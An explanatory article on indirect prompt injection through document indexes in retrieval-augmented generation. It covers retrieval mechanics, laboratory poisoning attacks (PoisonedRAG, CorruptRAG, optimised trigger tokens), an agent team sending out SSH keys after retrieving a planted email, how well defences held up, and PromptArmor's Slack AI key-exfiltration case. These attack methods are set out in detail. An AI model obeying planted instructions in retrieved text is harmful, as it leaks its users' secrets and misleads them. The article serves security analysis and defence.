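# Document indexes as an unauthenticated route for prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation

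## How stored documents reach a model's context

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents it was not trained on, without changing the model. Before the model answers, software searches a stored collection for text relevant to the question and adds what it finds to the model's input. Companies use RAG to let employees ask about sales figures, policies and old email threads in ordinary language, and some banks use it in the assistants inside their apps.

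The corpus is the stored collection of documents, messages and records. The context is all the text a model receives for one answer: the operator's instructions, the user's query and the passages retrieved from the corpus. Anyone who can add text to the corpus may therefore also be adding text to the model's context. A corpus writer is any person or process whose text can end up in the index. A corpus writer, such as the sender of an email, need not have an account with the organisation that runs the assistant. If a model follows instructions planted by a corpus writer, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the instructions did not come from the user.

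### From the source system to the prompt

Most company text is first stored outside the index, in systems such as file stores, customer databases and ticketing systems, and software called a connector copies it into the index. Microsoft's *Connectors overview*, which documents the connectors for Microsoft 365 Copilot, mentions over 100 ready-made ones, including connectors for Google Drive, Salesforce, Zendesk and Jira. Each copied item consists of the content, metadata such as a title and web address, and an access control list (ACL), which records who may read or change the item. After an administrator sets up the connector, it automatically checks the source for new content periodically. Some newer connectors skip the index and fetch text from the source when a user asks something, but that text still ends up in the model's context.

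Copilot does not need a connector for everything. Its index also covers a company's own files and, as Microsoft explains, each user's mailbox.

The software then cuts every document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, partly because the embedding model that processes them next accepts only so much text at once. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, gives the example of a model limited to 512 tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models process text. A chunk from the middle of a document does not include the document's letterhead or "From" line unless the pipeline keeps that information with it.

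The embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts with similar meanings get nearby coordinates. When a user asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector, because vectors from different models can't be meaningfully compared. The search engine then looks for the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. It can compare the question with every chunk or, as Microsoft describes for large collections, follow a graph of neighbouring vectors, which is faster but slightly less accurate.

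In the last step, as Microsoft's *Designing and developing a RAG solution* describes it, a coordinating program combines the top results with the user's query in a prompt and sends it to the language model. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "modified prompt". It contains the user's query and several passages the user may never have seen.

For new systems, Microsoft now recommends "agentic retrieval" instead of this classic pattern. A language model breaks the question into several narrower subqueries, and the search engine runs them in parallel. The retrieved passages are still pasted into the model's context at the end. If anything, a planted passage has more chances to be retrieved, because each subquery produces its own ranking.

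### How a planted passage wins a place

"Closest" needs a definition, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors u and v,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). Only direction counts: doubling every number in a vector leaves its score unchanged. The search engine ranks the chunks by this score and returns the best K, where K is a number that the developer picks.

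Consider a corpus with two genuine documents, a query at (1, 0) and K = 2. An attacker adds a third document. All the vectors have length 1, so each document's score is its first coordinate.

| Document | Vector | Similarity to the query | Rank | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 1 | Yes |
| Genuine A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 2 | Yes |
| Genuine B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 3 | No |

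The model now receives the planted document and A instead of A and B. The attacker has removed B from the model's context without modifying it or having permission to modify it.

The planted document scored 0.96, but to enter the context it only had to beat the K-th best genuine score. That score is 0.60 here, so 0.61 would have secured second place. According to Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search*, a vector search returns K results whenever the index holds at least K documents, even if none is very relevant to the question. A planted document can therefore get in with a low score on a subject that the genuine documents barely cover. Developers can set a minimum score (the feature is in preview), but this keeps out weak matches, and a well-placed planted document is a strong match.

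Authorship does not affect which documents reach the model's context. According to the same documentation, matching uses only vector data. Copilot's ranking uses more information, including freshness and the user's situation, but Microsoft states that Copilot ranks external and internal results equally.

The toy example makes the attack look easier than it usually is. Real embeddings have many more dimensions (1,536 in Microsoft's sample), and the attacker usually can't see the rest of the corpus or the exact query. Chang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the target query and can use the embedding model to measure how close a draft comes to it, but who can plant only one item and can't see the rest of the corpus. They consider planting one item practical, particularly where a corpus accepts text from "unverified parties", as with online sources and email systems.

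### One stream of tokens

Why would a model act on a planted passage when its context also contains the operator's instructions and the user's question?

In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data such as a surname, and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the surname to the database separately, as a value that it can never execute. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes commands from other material. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this to old telephone networks, where control tones and voices shared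 a line and a caller could operate the switch by whistling. This ended in the 1980s, when the phone system moved its control signals to a separate channel.

To help models tell the parts of the context apart, developers wrap each part in role tags, markers that label it as system instructions, user message or tool output (the usual label for retrieved text). They also train models to give the parts different authority. However, the tags are in the same stream as everything else. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags matter inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Only the tags differed, so the classifier had nothing else to learn from. They then applied it to text that reads like a user's request but carries the tool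 tag. In one model, style outweighed the tag, and the classifier gave this text an 87.6 per cent probability of being user text and 9.3 per cent of being tool output.

The same measure predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. This is a correlation across attacks, but it fits well with the explanation that a planted passage gains authority by sounding as if it came from someone with authority.

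Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that the problem is built in. On its way into the model, every token passes through one embedding function, whatever its origin, so the word "send" becomes the same vector in the operator's instructions and in a stranger's email. Now imagine a perfect detector that looks at one internal representation and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, its smallest possible error rate is

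½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It equals 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are indistinguishable. At TV = 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

The overlap is certain for single tokens at the model's input, which is unsurprising because a word like "the" doesn't identify who wrote it. Deeper in the network, representations also reflect neighbouring words and tags, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of deriving it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that the assumption holds for the models they examined. The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention within the shared stream, but it doesn't quantify how often attacks work. It also doesn't apply to some designs, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and systems where an outside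 program decides which actions the model may take.

Other researchers measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building this separation into the model's architecture, tests it on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test adds an unrelated instruction to either the instruction or the input, and a model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second.

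### The origin of indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people mostly thought of the attacker as the user, trying to get around a chatbot's rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of attacks by someone other than the user. They pointed out that retrieval "blurs the line between *data* and *instructions*", so an attacker could remotely target someone else's assistant by leaving text where the assistant would later retrieve it.

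"Not What You've Signed Up For" lists delivery routes for prompt injection that are still relevant. In passive delivery, an attacker places text in a web page, code repository or document collection and waits for a search to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, most obviously by email to a person whose assistant processes mail. The paper demonstrates the attack against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, where text on a web page could steer the model while remaining invisible to the person viewing the page. It also compares processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and outlines a worm in which an assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass the injection on to new victims.

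Much of this was forecast in 2023. Since then, researchers have disclosed flaws such as EchoLeak, a "zero-click" attack in which a single email could extract sensitive data without the recipient acting on the message. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

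### Permissions, deputies and exits

Companies use read permission to control who can see a document, which protects secrets, and write permission to control who can create or change one, which protects the content from tampering. A system can be strict about one and lax about the other. Email is an extreme case because only the owner may read a mailbox, but almost anyone in the world may put text into it.

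RAG products rely on read controls. Permission trimming uses the ACLs imported by the connector to remove search results that the user isn't allowed to read. This is a sensible protection against leaks, but it does very little against planted text, because the attacker wants the victim to be able to read it. An email addressed to the victim passes the check, and so does a document that a colleague has shared with the whole company.

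The assistant then acts as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. It can search the victim's files and mail because the victim can. The attacker can't search them, but can write text that the assistant processes while it has that access. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and the damage when the deputy is a language model.

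To steal data, the attacker also needs an exit channel, a route by which the data leaves. Greshake and colleagues noted that the assistant's own tools could provide one, since a model that can call outside services can also contact the attacker. A web image can also serve as an exit channel. If the assistant's answer includes an image whose address points to the attacker's server and has confidential text appended, the victim's software may request the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker. Some attacks need no exit channel. In the scenarios that RoyChowdhury and colleagues built around Copilot, the damage was a false answer that a manager might act on.

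### Three senses of "unauthenticated"

People who call document indexes an unauthenticated route into a model can mean different things by it, and the remedies differ accordingly.

"Unauthenticated" may mean that the writer has no account, as when a stranger sends an email or fills in a public form and the text enters the corpus without any login. Bank transfers are a borderline case. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe their security firm's test of the assistant at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. A transfer of €0.02 was enough to get text into a customer's context through the payment's description field. Somebody had presumably verified the payer's identity, but only to let them send money, not to let them influence another customer's assistant.

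The writer may also have an account but no authority over the reader's assistant. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an untrusted employee who logs in properly, creates a document in the ordinary way and shares it. The employee can change what Copilot answers from the victim's other documents without having any permissions on them. A login helps the company identify whom to question afterwards, but it does not stop the text from reaching the model.

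The remaining sense of "unauthenticated" concerns the passage rather than the person, because nobody checks where a text came from when the system retrieves it. A pipeline could attach a provenance label to each passage, stating its source and how far to trust it, and act on the label before the passage reaches the model. There is little research on checks at the corpus itself. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by the point in the pipeline where each one first intervenes. Forty-two of the attacks start by poisoning the corpus, while only four of the defences start with the corpus's integrity and provenance. The counts depend on which papers the survey selected, and 33 of the other defences do act on passages during or after retrieval, many by looking for text that seems abnormal. These filters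 have little to detect in a planted passage that reads like ordinary business prose.

Requiring every writer to log in would stop strangers from adding text to the index by email, but it would also stop customers from emailing the inbox. An employee's document would remain in the index.

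## Laboratory tests of whether a planted text gets retrieved

A planted document has no effect until a search retrieves it, and a search over millions of documents returns only a handful. Between 2024 and 2026, three research groups measured how hard it is to write a text that gets retrieved. They used public datasets and systems they had built themselves, so their results don't show that any particular product is vulnerable. This setup let them repeat each attack over hundreds of questions and count how often it worked.

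### Two conditions for a false answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied an attacker who wants a RAG system to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. In their running example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the attacker's answer is Tim Cook. The planted text must be among the k texts that the search engine returns for the question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition). The researchers checked the generation condition by showing a model only the planted text, and they generated a new text if the model didn't give the attacker's answer.

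A planted text must match the question closely enough to be retrieved, and it must also support the false answer. These conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeats the question matches it almost perfectly but contains no answer. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and they put the question in front of it so that the search engine would retrieve the text.

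The attacker in this study can't read the corpus or use or inspect the system's language model, but can add five texts to the corpus for each target question. In the "black-box" version, the attacker can't query the embedding model either. In the "white-box" version, the attacker knows the embedding model's parameters and uses them to tune the front part of each added text.

Zou and colleagues used 100 factual questions from each of three benchmarks, whose corpora held 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia and the web. The system retrieved five texts per question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. With five planted texts per question, the black-box attack produced the chosen false answer for 97 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions, 99 per cent from HotpotQA and 91 per cent from MS MARCO.

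The researchers also ran other attacks for comparison, which show that a planted text must both be retrieved and lead the model to the false answer. On Natural Questions, the search engine always retrieved texts that only repeated the question, but the model gave the false answer just 3 per cent of the time. The search engine never retrieved character strings optimised only to make the model give the false answer, and these succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

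The 97 per cent success rate is weaker evidence of a flaw in the language model than it looks, because almost all the text the model was given was planted. The attacker planted five texts, the system retrieved five, and about 96 per cent of what it retrieved was planted. A careful human given the same five passages might well have answered "Tim Cook" too. When the researchers had the system retrieve 50 texts instead, nine out of ten passages were genuine and success on HotpotQA fell to 41 per cent, which is still high for such a small share of planted text.

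The attack is also probably hard to notice by testing the assistant with ordinary questions. In the black-box version, the assistant retrieved a planted text for 0.3 per cent of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed.

### One text against several genuine ones

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes planting more texts than there are genuine ones as a weakness in an attack. It takes more work and leaves more for a defender to find. One new document about an obscure procedure is unremarkable in a company's file store, but five that all give the same surprising answer form a noticeable pattern.

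To see how many genuine texts an attacker has to compete with, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each of the top five results for 50 Natural Questions queries supported the correct answer. For most queries, fewer than three did. An attacker would therefore usually need more than one planted text to outnumber the supporting texts, and five is more than enough.

They then limited the earlier attack to one text per question. The search engine still retrieved that text 99 per cent of the time, but the attack's success rate on Natural Questions dropped to between 52 and 69 per cent, depending on the language model. Persuading the model had become harder because it could now also read accurate information.

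The researchers' own attack, CorruptRAG, addresses this. The planted text again starts with the question, but the rest describes the correct answer as out of date, making the model more likely to discount the genuine passages next to it. In one variant, a language model rewrites the planted text as ordinary prose so it also affects related questions. With one planted text per question, CorruptRAG succeeded 85 to 97 per cent of the time on Natural Questions across four OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4o-mini. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five made little difference.

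CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker can ask the system for it beforehand. An employee could query a company's internal assistant this way, but a stranger who can only send email could not.

### Getting an instruction retrieved

The texts in these two studies contain false statements but no commands, so strictly speaking they aren't indirect prompt injections. False statements are easier to get retrieved than commands, because a false statement about travel expenses is still relevant to a question about travel expenses, while a command to send someone's files to an outside server is unrelated to the question the victim will ask.

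Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026) argue that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection did not examine whether the malicious text would be retrieved. Some researchers put the text in the "latest email" and had the user ask about the latest email. Others used a corpus with only one malicious text in it. Such tests show what a model does with an injected instruction once it has received it.

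The researchers planted a generic instruction in the corpora of 11 retrieval benchmarks. It told the model to give a fixed reply whatever the question. They then ran 100 of each benchmark's ordinary queries and checked the top five results. The search engine never retrieved the instruction, whether the corpus was large or small.

This finding is about off-topic instructions. In the full version of the paper, Chang and colleagues also planted unoptimised false statements about the subject of the question. The search engine retrieved these for 46 per cent of questions on MS MARCO, 56 per cent on Natural Questions and 100 per cent on HotpotQA. An attacker who only wants to spread a false answer therefore often needs no special technique to get it retrieved.

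For instructions, the researchers split the planted text into two fragments. The attack fragment carries the instruction. The trigger fragment, a few tokens long, has the sole job of making the whole text look relevant to the search engine. Write q for the query, a for the attack fragment, x for the trigger fragment and E for the embedding model. With sim standing for cosine similarity, the search engine retrieves the planted text if

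sim(E(q), E(x ∥ a)) > s_K(q)

where x ∥ a is the trigger followed by the instruction, and s_K(q) is the score of the K-th best genuine document for that query. The experiments use K = 5, so the planted text has to beat the fifth-best genuine document.

The attacker can measure the left side but can't see the documents that determine the right side, so the practical strategy is to make the left side as large as possible and hope that it is large enough. Chang and colleagues prove that finding a short trigger guaranteed to clear the threshold is NP-hard, even for a very simple kind of embedding, so no known efficient method always finds one.

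The cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique from the 1990s, can find a good trigger, though not necessarily the best one. A program draws thousands of random token sequences, attaches each one to the instruction and measures how similar the result is to the query. It keeps the best-scoring fifth and draws the next batch to favour the tokens that appeared in each position. After up to 30 rounds, most of the sequences it draws score highly. The method works because many embedding models combine information from all tokens in a way that depends little on their order, so each well-chosen token raises the score more or less independently of the others.

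The search needs at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model. These calls cost $0.21 per target query with models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and $0.76 with the most expensive model tested. With open models that the attacker can run on a single high-end graphics processor, the search took a few minutes.

With a ten-token trigger, a single planted text reached the top five results for an average of 94.1 per cent of queries. The rate was above 97 per cent on eight of the 11 benchmarks and lowest on MS MARCO, at 74 per cent. With a three-token trigger, the average was only 28.4 per cent. Copying the query into the planted text worked very well for false statements but much less well for instructions. On ArguAna, where each query is a long argument, this method got the text into the top five only about 20 per cent of the time.

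The abstract's "near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models" combines two separate experiments, which left most of the 88 possible combinations untested. The researchers tested the 11 benchmarks with one small open embedding model. They compared the eight embedding models only on FiQA, a benchmark of financial questions, where the retrieval rate was 90 per cent for OpenAI's model and 100 per cent for the rest.

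Corpus size did not matter, even though planted text has more competitors in a larger corpus. The attack succeeded almost every time on a corpus of 5.4 million documents and on one of 36,000. Its success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the query. On the smaller corpus, where the attack never failed, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64. On MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for queries where the attack worked and up to 0.82 where it failed. In a company, the hardest question to target would therefore be one that dozens of good documents answer.

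### From a retrieved email to a stolen key

To test the whole chain, Chang and colleagues used real mailboxes from Enron, the energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions that a particular user might ask about their mail, and planted one malicious email per question. In the most damaging test, the user asks for a summary of emails on a topic, and the planted email is meant to make the assistant run a program that sends out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers.

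The assistant in this test was a team of GPT-4o agents. A coordinating agent gave tasks to others that searched mail, wrote code or ran it. The attack succeeded in 80 per cent of runs, averaged over five repetitions (the abstract gives the figure as "over 80%"). The effect is large, but the sample is small, with only ten questions from one mailbox.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old. This matters little for the retrieval result, because the embedding model and the corpus determine the ranking, although the agents do write their own search queries. Whether the assistant then follows the email's instructions depends on GPT-4o and even more on how the agents are organised. When a single GPT-4o agent did all the work, it ran the malicious program in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases. The researchers suspect that the agent running the code in the team sees neither the email nor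 the user's request, and so treats the program it receives from a teammate as legitimate. The 80 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what a current assistant would do, but newer models are still vulnerable. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), GPT-5.3 was the most resistant of five models, yet 47 per cent of attacks succeeded against it once the planted text was in its context.

The 80 per cent is also weak evidence that the trigger search itself helped, because copying the user's question into the email also got it retrieved every time in this test, and led to theft in 56 per cent of runs. The highest rate came from an email that contained both the question and an optimised trigger. The benefit of the trigger is clearer in another test, where the user asked the assistant to draft and send a reply and the planted email was written to spread through that reply. The agent often rephrased the question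 before searching. An email with the copied question then reached the top five only 56 per cent of the time, while one with a trigger always did.

### How the defences fared

All three groups tested defences against their own attacks. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions from the two studies of false answers. The language models differ between rows, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

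| Defence | Planted text | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the query before searching | Zou and colleagues, five texts | 97% | 87% |
| Reword the query before searching | Zhang and colleagues, one text | 97% | 91% |
| Delete exact duplicates | Zou and colleagues, five texts | 97% | 97% |
| Warn the model about injected instructions | Explicit instruction, one text | 78% | 63% |
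| Warn the model about injected instructions | Zhang and colleagues, one text | 94% | 94% |
| Add more correct passages | Method of Zou and colleagues, one text | 69% | 14% |
| Add more correct passages | Zhang and colleagues, one text | 97% | 80% |

Rewording the query often fails to stop planted text from being retrieved, even when the attacker has tuned the text to one phrasing, because differently worded versions of a question get similar vectors. Chang and colleagues found that the retrieval rate under this defence stayed above 90 per cent on eight of their 11 benchmarks, though it fell to around 44 per cent on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers. The attacker can also tune the trigger to several phrasings at once. On MS MARCO, this raised the rate under the defence from 67.9 to 79.1 per cent, which is higher than it had been with no defence.

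Adding correct passages worked well against the older attack, which relies on outnumbering them, but much less well against CorruptRAG, which discredits them. This defense also requires the defender to already have reliable passages on whatever question the attacker has chosen.

Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to inspect texts for signs of an attack. It flagged 95 per cent of the texts with an explicit instruction but only 10 per cent of the CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean cases. The low rate for CorruptRAG is expected of a detector that looks for commands, because a false sentence about which policy is current contains no command and the detector cannot check whether it is true.

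Another common proposal is to filter by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Chang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 154.1 for their planted texts, which were strings of tokens from an automated search, and 46.6 for genuine ones. Repeating the planted text once within the same document lowered its perplexity to 14.4, because repetition is easy for a language model to predict. They conclude that perplexity filtering is fundamentally flawed. That may be too strong, since they didn't test a filter that also flags unusually low perplexity or repeated passages. Such a filter would still miss the texts in the PoisonedRAG experiments, which GPT-4 wrote in fluent prose and which Zou and colleagues could not reliably distinguish from genuine texts by perplexity.

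The last defence Chang and colleagues tried was blanking out random tokens in each document, hoping to hit the trigger. On FiQA, the retrieval rate stayed at 100 per cent with ten tokens blanked. It did fall when they blanked exactly the trigger tokens, but a defender doesn't know which tokens those are, and many are common words.

A defence from outside these three studies has better reported results. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) examine the language model's internal activations as it answers, instead of the documents. They trained a classifier on activations from correct answers and from answers produced by known poisoning attacks. It caught about 98 per cent of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the correct ones. The models were small and are now old, ranging from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. A company that rents a closed model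 over the internet can't see its activations, so only the model's provider could run such a check.

### How realistic the attacker is

The attacks depend on the attacker knowing what the victim will ask. In the Enron test the questions came from the victim's own mail history, which an outsider wouldn't have. Some workplace questions are easy to guess, though, such as how to claim travel expenses, and the tests with reworded queries suggest that a rough guess is often, but not always, enough. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) classified the failures of its own attack by cause and found that the largest group, 43.5 per cent, occurred because a reworded query had changed what the search engine retrieved. An attacker can also target a whole subject. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes an attack called GASLITE that tunes a text to the range of queries people might ask about a concept. Another option is to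 prepare for many separate questions. Triggers for 100 questions cost $21, at $0.21 each, although 100 strange emails in one mailbox would attract attention.

Lack of access to the embedding model is a more serious obstacle for planted instructions. A trigger works reliably only on the model the attacker tuned it for or a close relative. On FiQA, triggers made with a small Qwen model reached the top five only 10 per cent of the time when the system used OpenAI's model. Triggers made with OpenAI's model carried over better, averaging 74 per cent across the eight models. Chang and colleagues conclude that the attacker probably needs some knowledge of the target's embedding model, or a good guess. Many developers use commercial embedding models that anyone can rent. A private model makes triggers harder to find, but it does not prevent false statements from being retrieved for their subject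 matter.

These experiments differ most from real products in the rest of the search pipeline. Most benchmark documents are short, while products cut long documents into chunks before indexing them. *Confundo* (2026) finds that existing attacks work only when a system skips this preparation, for example because the documents are very short. An attacker tunes a text as a whole, but the index may store it in pieces that score quite differently from the whole. Chunking protects a company less against text planted in emails than in long reports, since a short email can fit into one chunk.

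Many products also use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each search result and reorders the results. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that even a reranker trained only on harmless data makes existing attacks aimed at particular questions largely ineffective. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) similarly finds that many planted texts score highly in the initial search but drop out during reranking. Each paper also presents a new attack that is designed with the reranker in mind and does better than the existing ones. Rerankers therefore hinder the attacks described here, but probably only temporarily.

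Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither reranking nor hybrid search, which combines vector similarity with keyword matching. In *Semantic Chameleon*, switching from vector search to hybrid search cut the retrieval success of one attack from 38 per cent to zero. That attack was more fragile than one using a single planted document, because it worked only if the search engine retrieved two planted documents together. Hybrid search might also be less effective against a text that begins with the victim's question, because such a text matches on keywords as well.

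## Any member of a workspace: Slack AI in 2024

The retrieval experiments used systems that researchers had built for testing. In August 2024 PromptArmor, a company that monitors the AI features in its customers' software, demonstrated an indirect prompt injection in Slack AI, a commercial assistant inside the workplace messaging service Slack. Each Slack customer has a workspace divided into channels. Any member of the workspace can search and read a public channel, even one they have never joined, but only a private channel's members can read it.

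Slack AI uses RAG to let members ask questions about all these messages in ordinary language. In an engineering post, Slack explains how it tried to keep the answers private. The software fetches messages using the access control list of the person asking and reuses the code behind Slack's ordinary search, so it never returns a result that person couldn't have found by searching. Only that person sees the answer. Slack also ran the language model on infrastructure it controlled and did not train models on customers' messages.

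Nothing PromptArmor found suggests that any of these protections malfunctioned.

### From a one-member channel to an outside server

The victim in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* is a developer who has saved an API key in a private channel with no other members. An API key is a credential, like a password, that one program uses to identify itself to another. The attacker belongs to the same workspace but can't open the private channel and doesn't know the key.

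The attacker creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts a message there. The message names the service that the key belongs to and instructs the model to answer anyone who asks for the key with a fake error notice and a link for logging in again. The link leads to the attacker's server. Since the attacker doesn't have the key, the link's address contains a placeholder, which the message tells the model to replace with the key.

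Later, the developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both the developer's private note and the attacker's message, and the software puts them into one context. The model follows the planted instruction and copies the key from the note into the link. If the developer clicks, the browser requests that address from the attacker's server, and the attacker, who never has to use Slack AI, reads the key in the server's log.

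This instruction was easier to get retrieved than those in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, where a generic command never reached the top five results. PromptArmor's message named the same service and the same kind of credential as the developer's question. A colleague could guess such a question fairly easily, because colleagues tend to know which services their company uses. PromptArmor suggests that an attacker might not need to name the particular secret, since the developer's query also brought up other messages about API keys, but it inferred this from one search and didn't demonstrate it.

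The attacker chose a public channel, which every member may read, and left it with no other members so that practically nobody would see the message. Other members find such a channel only if they search for it, and PromptArmor points out that large workspaces accumulate more channels than anyone can keep track of. The developer's assistant could also have read a direct message to the developer, but the developer would have seen it arrive.

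A developer who became suspicious would also have had little evidence pointing to the attacker. Slack AI adds citations to its answers, but this one cited only the developer's private channel. The planted message wasn't on the first page of ordinary search results, which suggests that the software passed the model more results than a person would normally look at, or ranked them differently.

In a second demonstration, the planted message concerned a named person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asked for a summary of that person's messages, Slack AI displayed a phishing link. This attack needed no secret in the context. The citation pointed to the attacker's channel, which left a trace of the attack. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

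PromptArmor's screenshots show that the attack could work. The company wrote that the model had "a high likelihood" of following planted instructions, but it didn't publish a success rate or say how many attempts failed.

### Every read was allowed

Slack's permissions applied at each step at which Slack delivered text to somebody:

| Step | Who receives the text | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| The search fetches the key | The developer's assistant | The developer belongs to the private channel |
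| The search fetches the planted message | The developer's assistant | Every member may read public channels |
| Slack AI displays the answer | The developer | Only the person asking may see it |
| The browser opens the link | The attacker's server | None applies, because nobody is reading anything in Slack |

The attacker read neither the private channel nor the answer, and Slack AI acted as the confused deputy.

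A little notation shows what the permission check covers. Write R(u) for everything that user u may read, and C for the set of messages in the context when the developer v asks a question. Slack's rule is

C ⊆ R(v)

which means that the developer may read every message in the context. The secret s is in R(v), and so is the planted message p, so a context containing both satisfies the rule. The attacker a may not read s, but the rule never refers to R(a), because the attacker isn't asking for anything. Checking the rule more carefully, or checking it twice, would have made no difference.

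The missing rule would govern where text may go after someone has legitimately read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, distinguishes access control, which determines whether a program gets a piece of information, from information-flow control, which tracks the information afterwards and restricts where it can go. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents, not including the Slack case, and finds a failure of information flow in each.

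In the Slack case, a strict flow rule would allow text computed from C to travel to a destination d only if C ⊆ R(d), where R(d) is what the people behind that destination may read. The text could then reach the developer's screen but not the attacker's server. The rule is blunt enough that it would also block an innocent link to a software vendor's manual if the assistant had used anything private to adapt the address. Because the model mixes its inputs, it is hard to tell which messages influenced which words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separating those influences as an open research problem.

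Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose a different extension of the read check in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. They argue that every user involved in an interaction, not just the one who asks, should be authorised to read everything in the context. If Alice's assistant drafts a reply to Bob, it should use only documents that Bob may read too.

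The proposal may not have protected Slack's users, since the answer had only one intended reader. It would help if "involved" included the people who wrote the retrieved messages. Under that reading, the attacker's message and the key could never have shared a context, because the attacker couldn't read the private channel. But the assistant also couldn't combine a developer's private notes with a helpful public post by a colleague outside the private channel, which people want a workplace search to do.

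### Files by authors outside the workspace

PromptArmor finished its tests before 14 August 2024. From that date, according to a help page from the time, Slack also used most types of uploaded files in its AI search answers, with exceptions including images and spreadsheets. The feature was on by default, but workspace owners and administrators could restrict it.

Members usually write the messages they post, but they often upload files that someone else wrote. The author may be a supplier sending a quotation, a job applicant or someone whose PDF an employee found on the web, and none of these people needs an account. The author can hide an instruction in white text on a white page, so the employee who uploads the file may not notice it. Slack records which member uploaded the file and who may open it, but its permission system doesn't cover the author.

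An outside author has less control than a colleague because someone else must upload the file and choose where to put it. A file in a public channel could enter the context of any member who asks a related question, while one in a direct message could affect only the people in that conversation. An outsider will probably also have more trouble guessing what members ask.

PromptArmor said it had not tested injection through files but called it "highly likely" to work. That seems reasonable, since the model receives text from files and messages in the same stream, but Slack might have processed files in a way that hindered an attack. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* notes that Salesforce didn't reply to a reporter's question about this route.

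Outsiders have other ways to get text into a workspace. On paid plans, any member of a channel can by default create an email address for it, and "anyone with the email address" can then send mail to the channel, according to Slack's instructions. Slack Connect lets people from other organisations join a channel, and even the more restrictive of the two invitation types Slack describes allows them to post messages and add files. PromptArmor tested neither route. Both matter because Slack's main reassurance was that the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace.

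### Slack's reply

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August. Slack replied the next day, and over the following days the two companies exchanged questions, videos and screenshots. On 19 August Slack told PromptArmor that it considered the evidence insufficient. It wrote that the information requested in the first video was in a public channel, and that any member can search and view public channels whether or not they have joined them. Slack called this "intended behavior."

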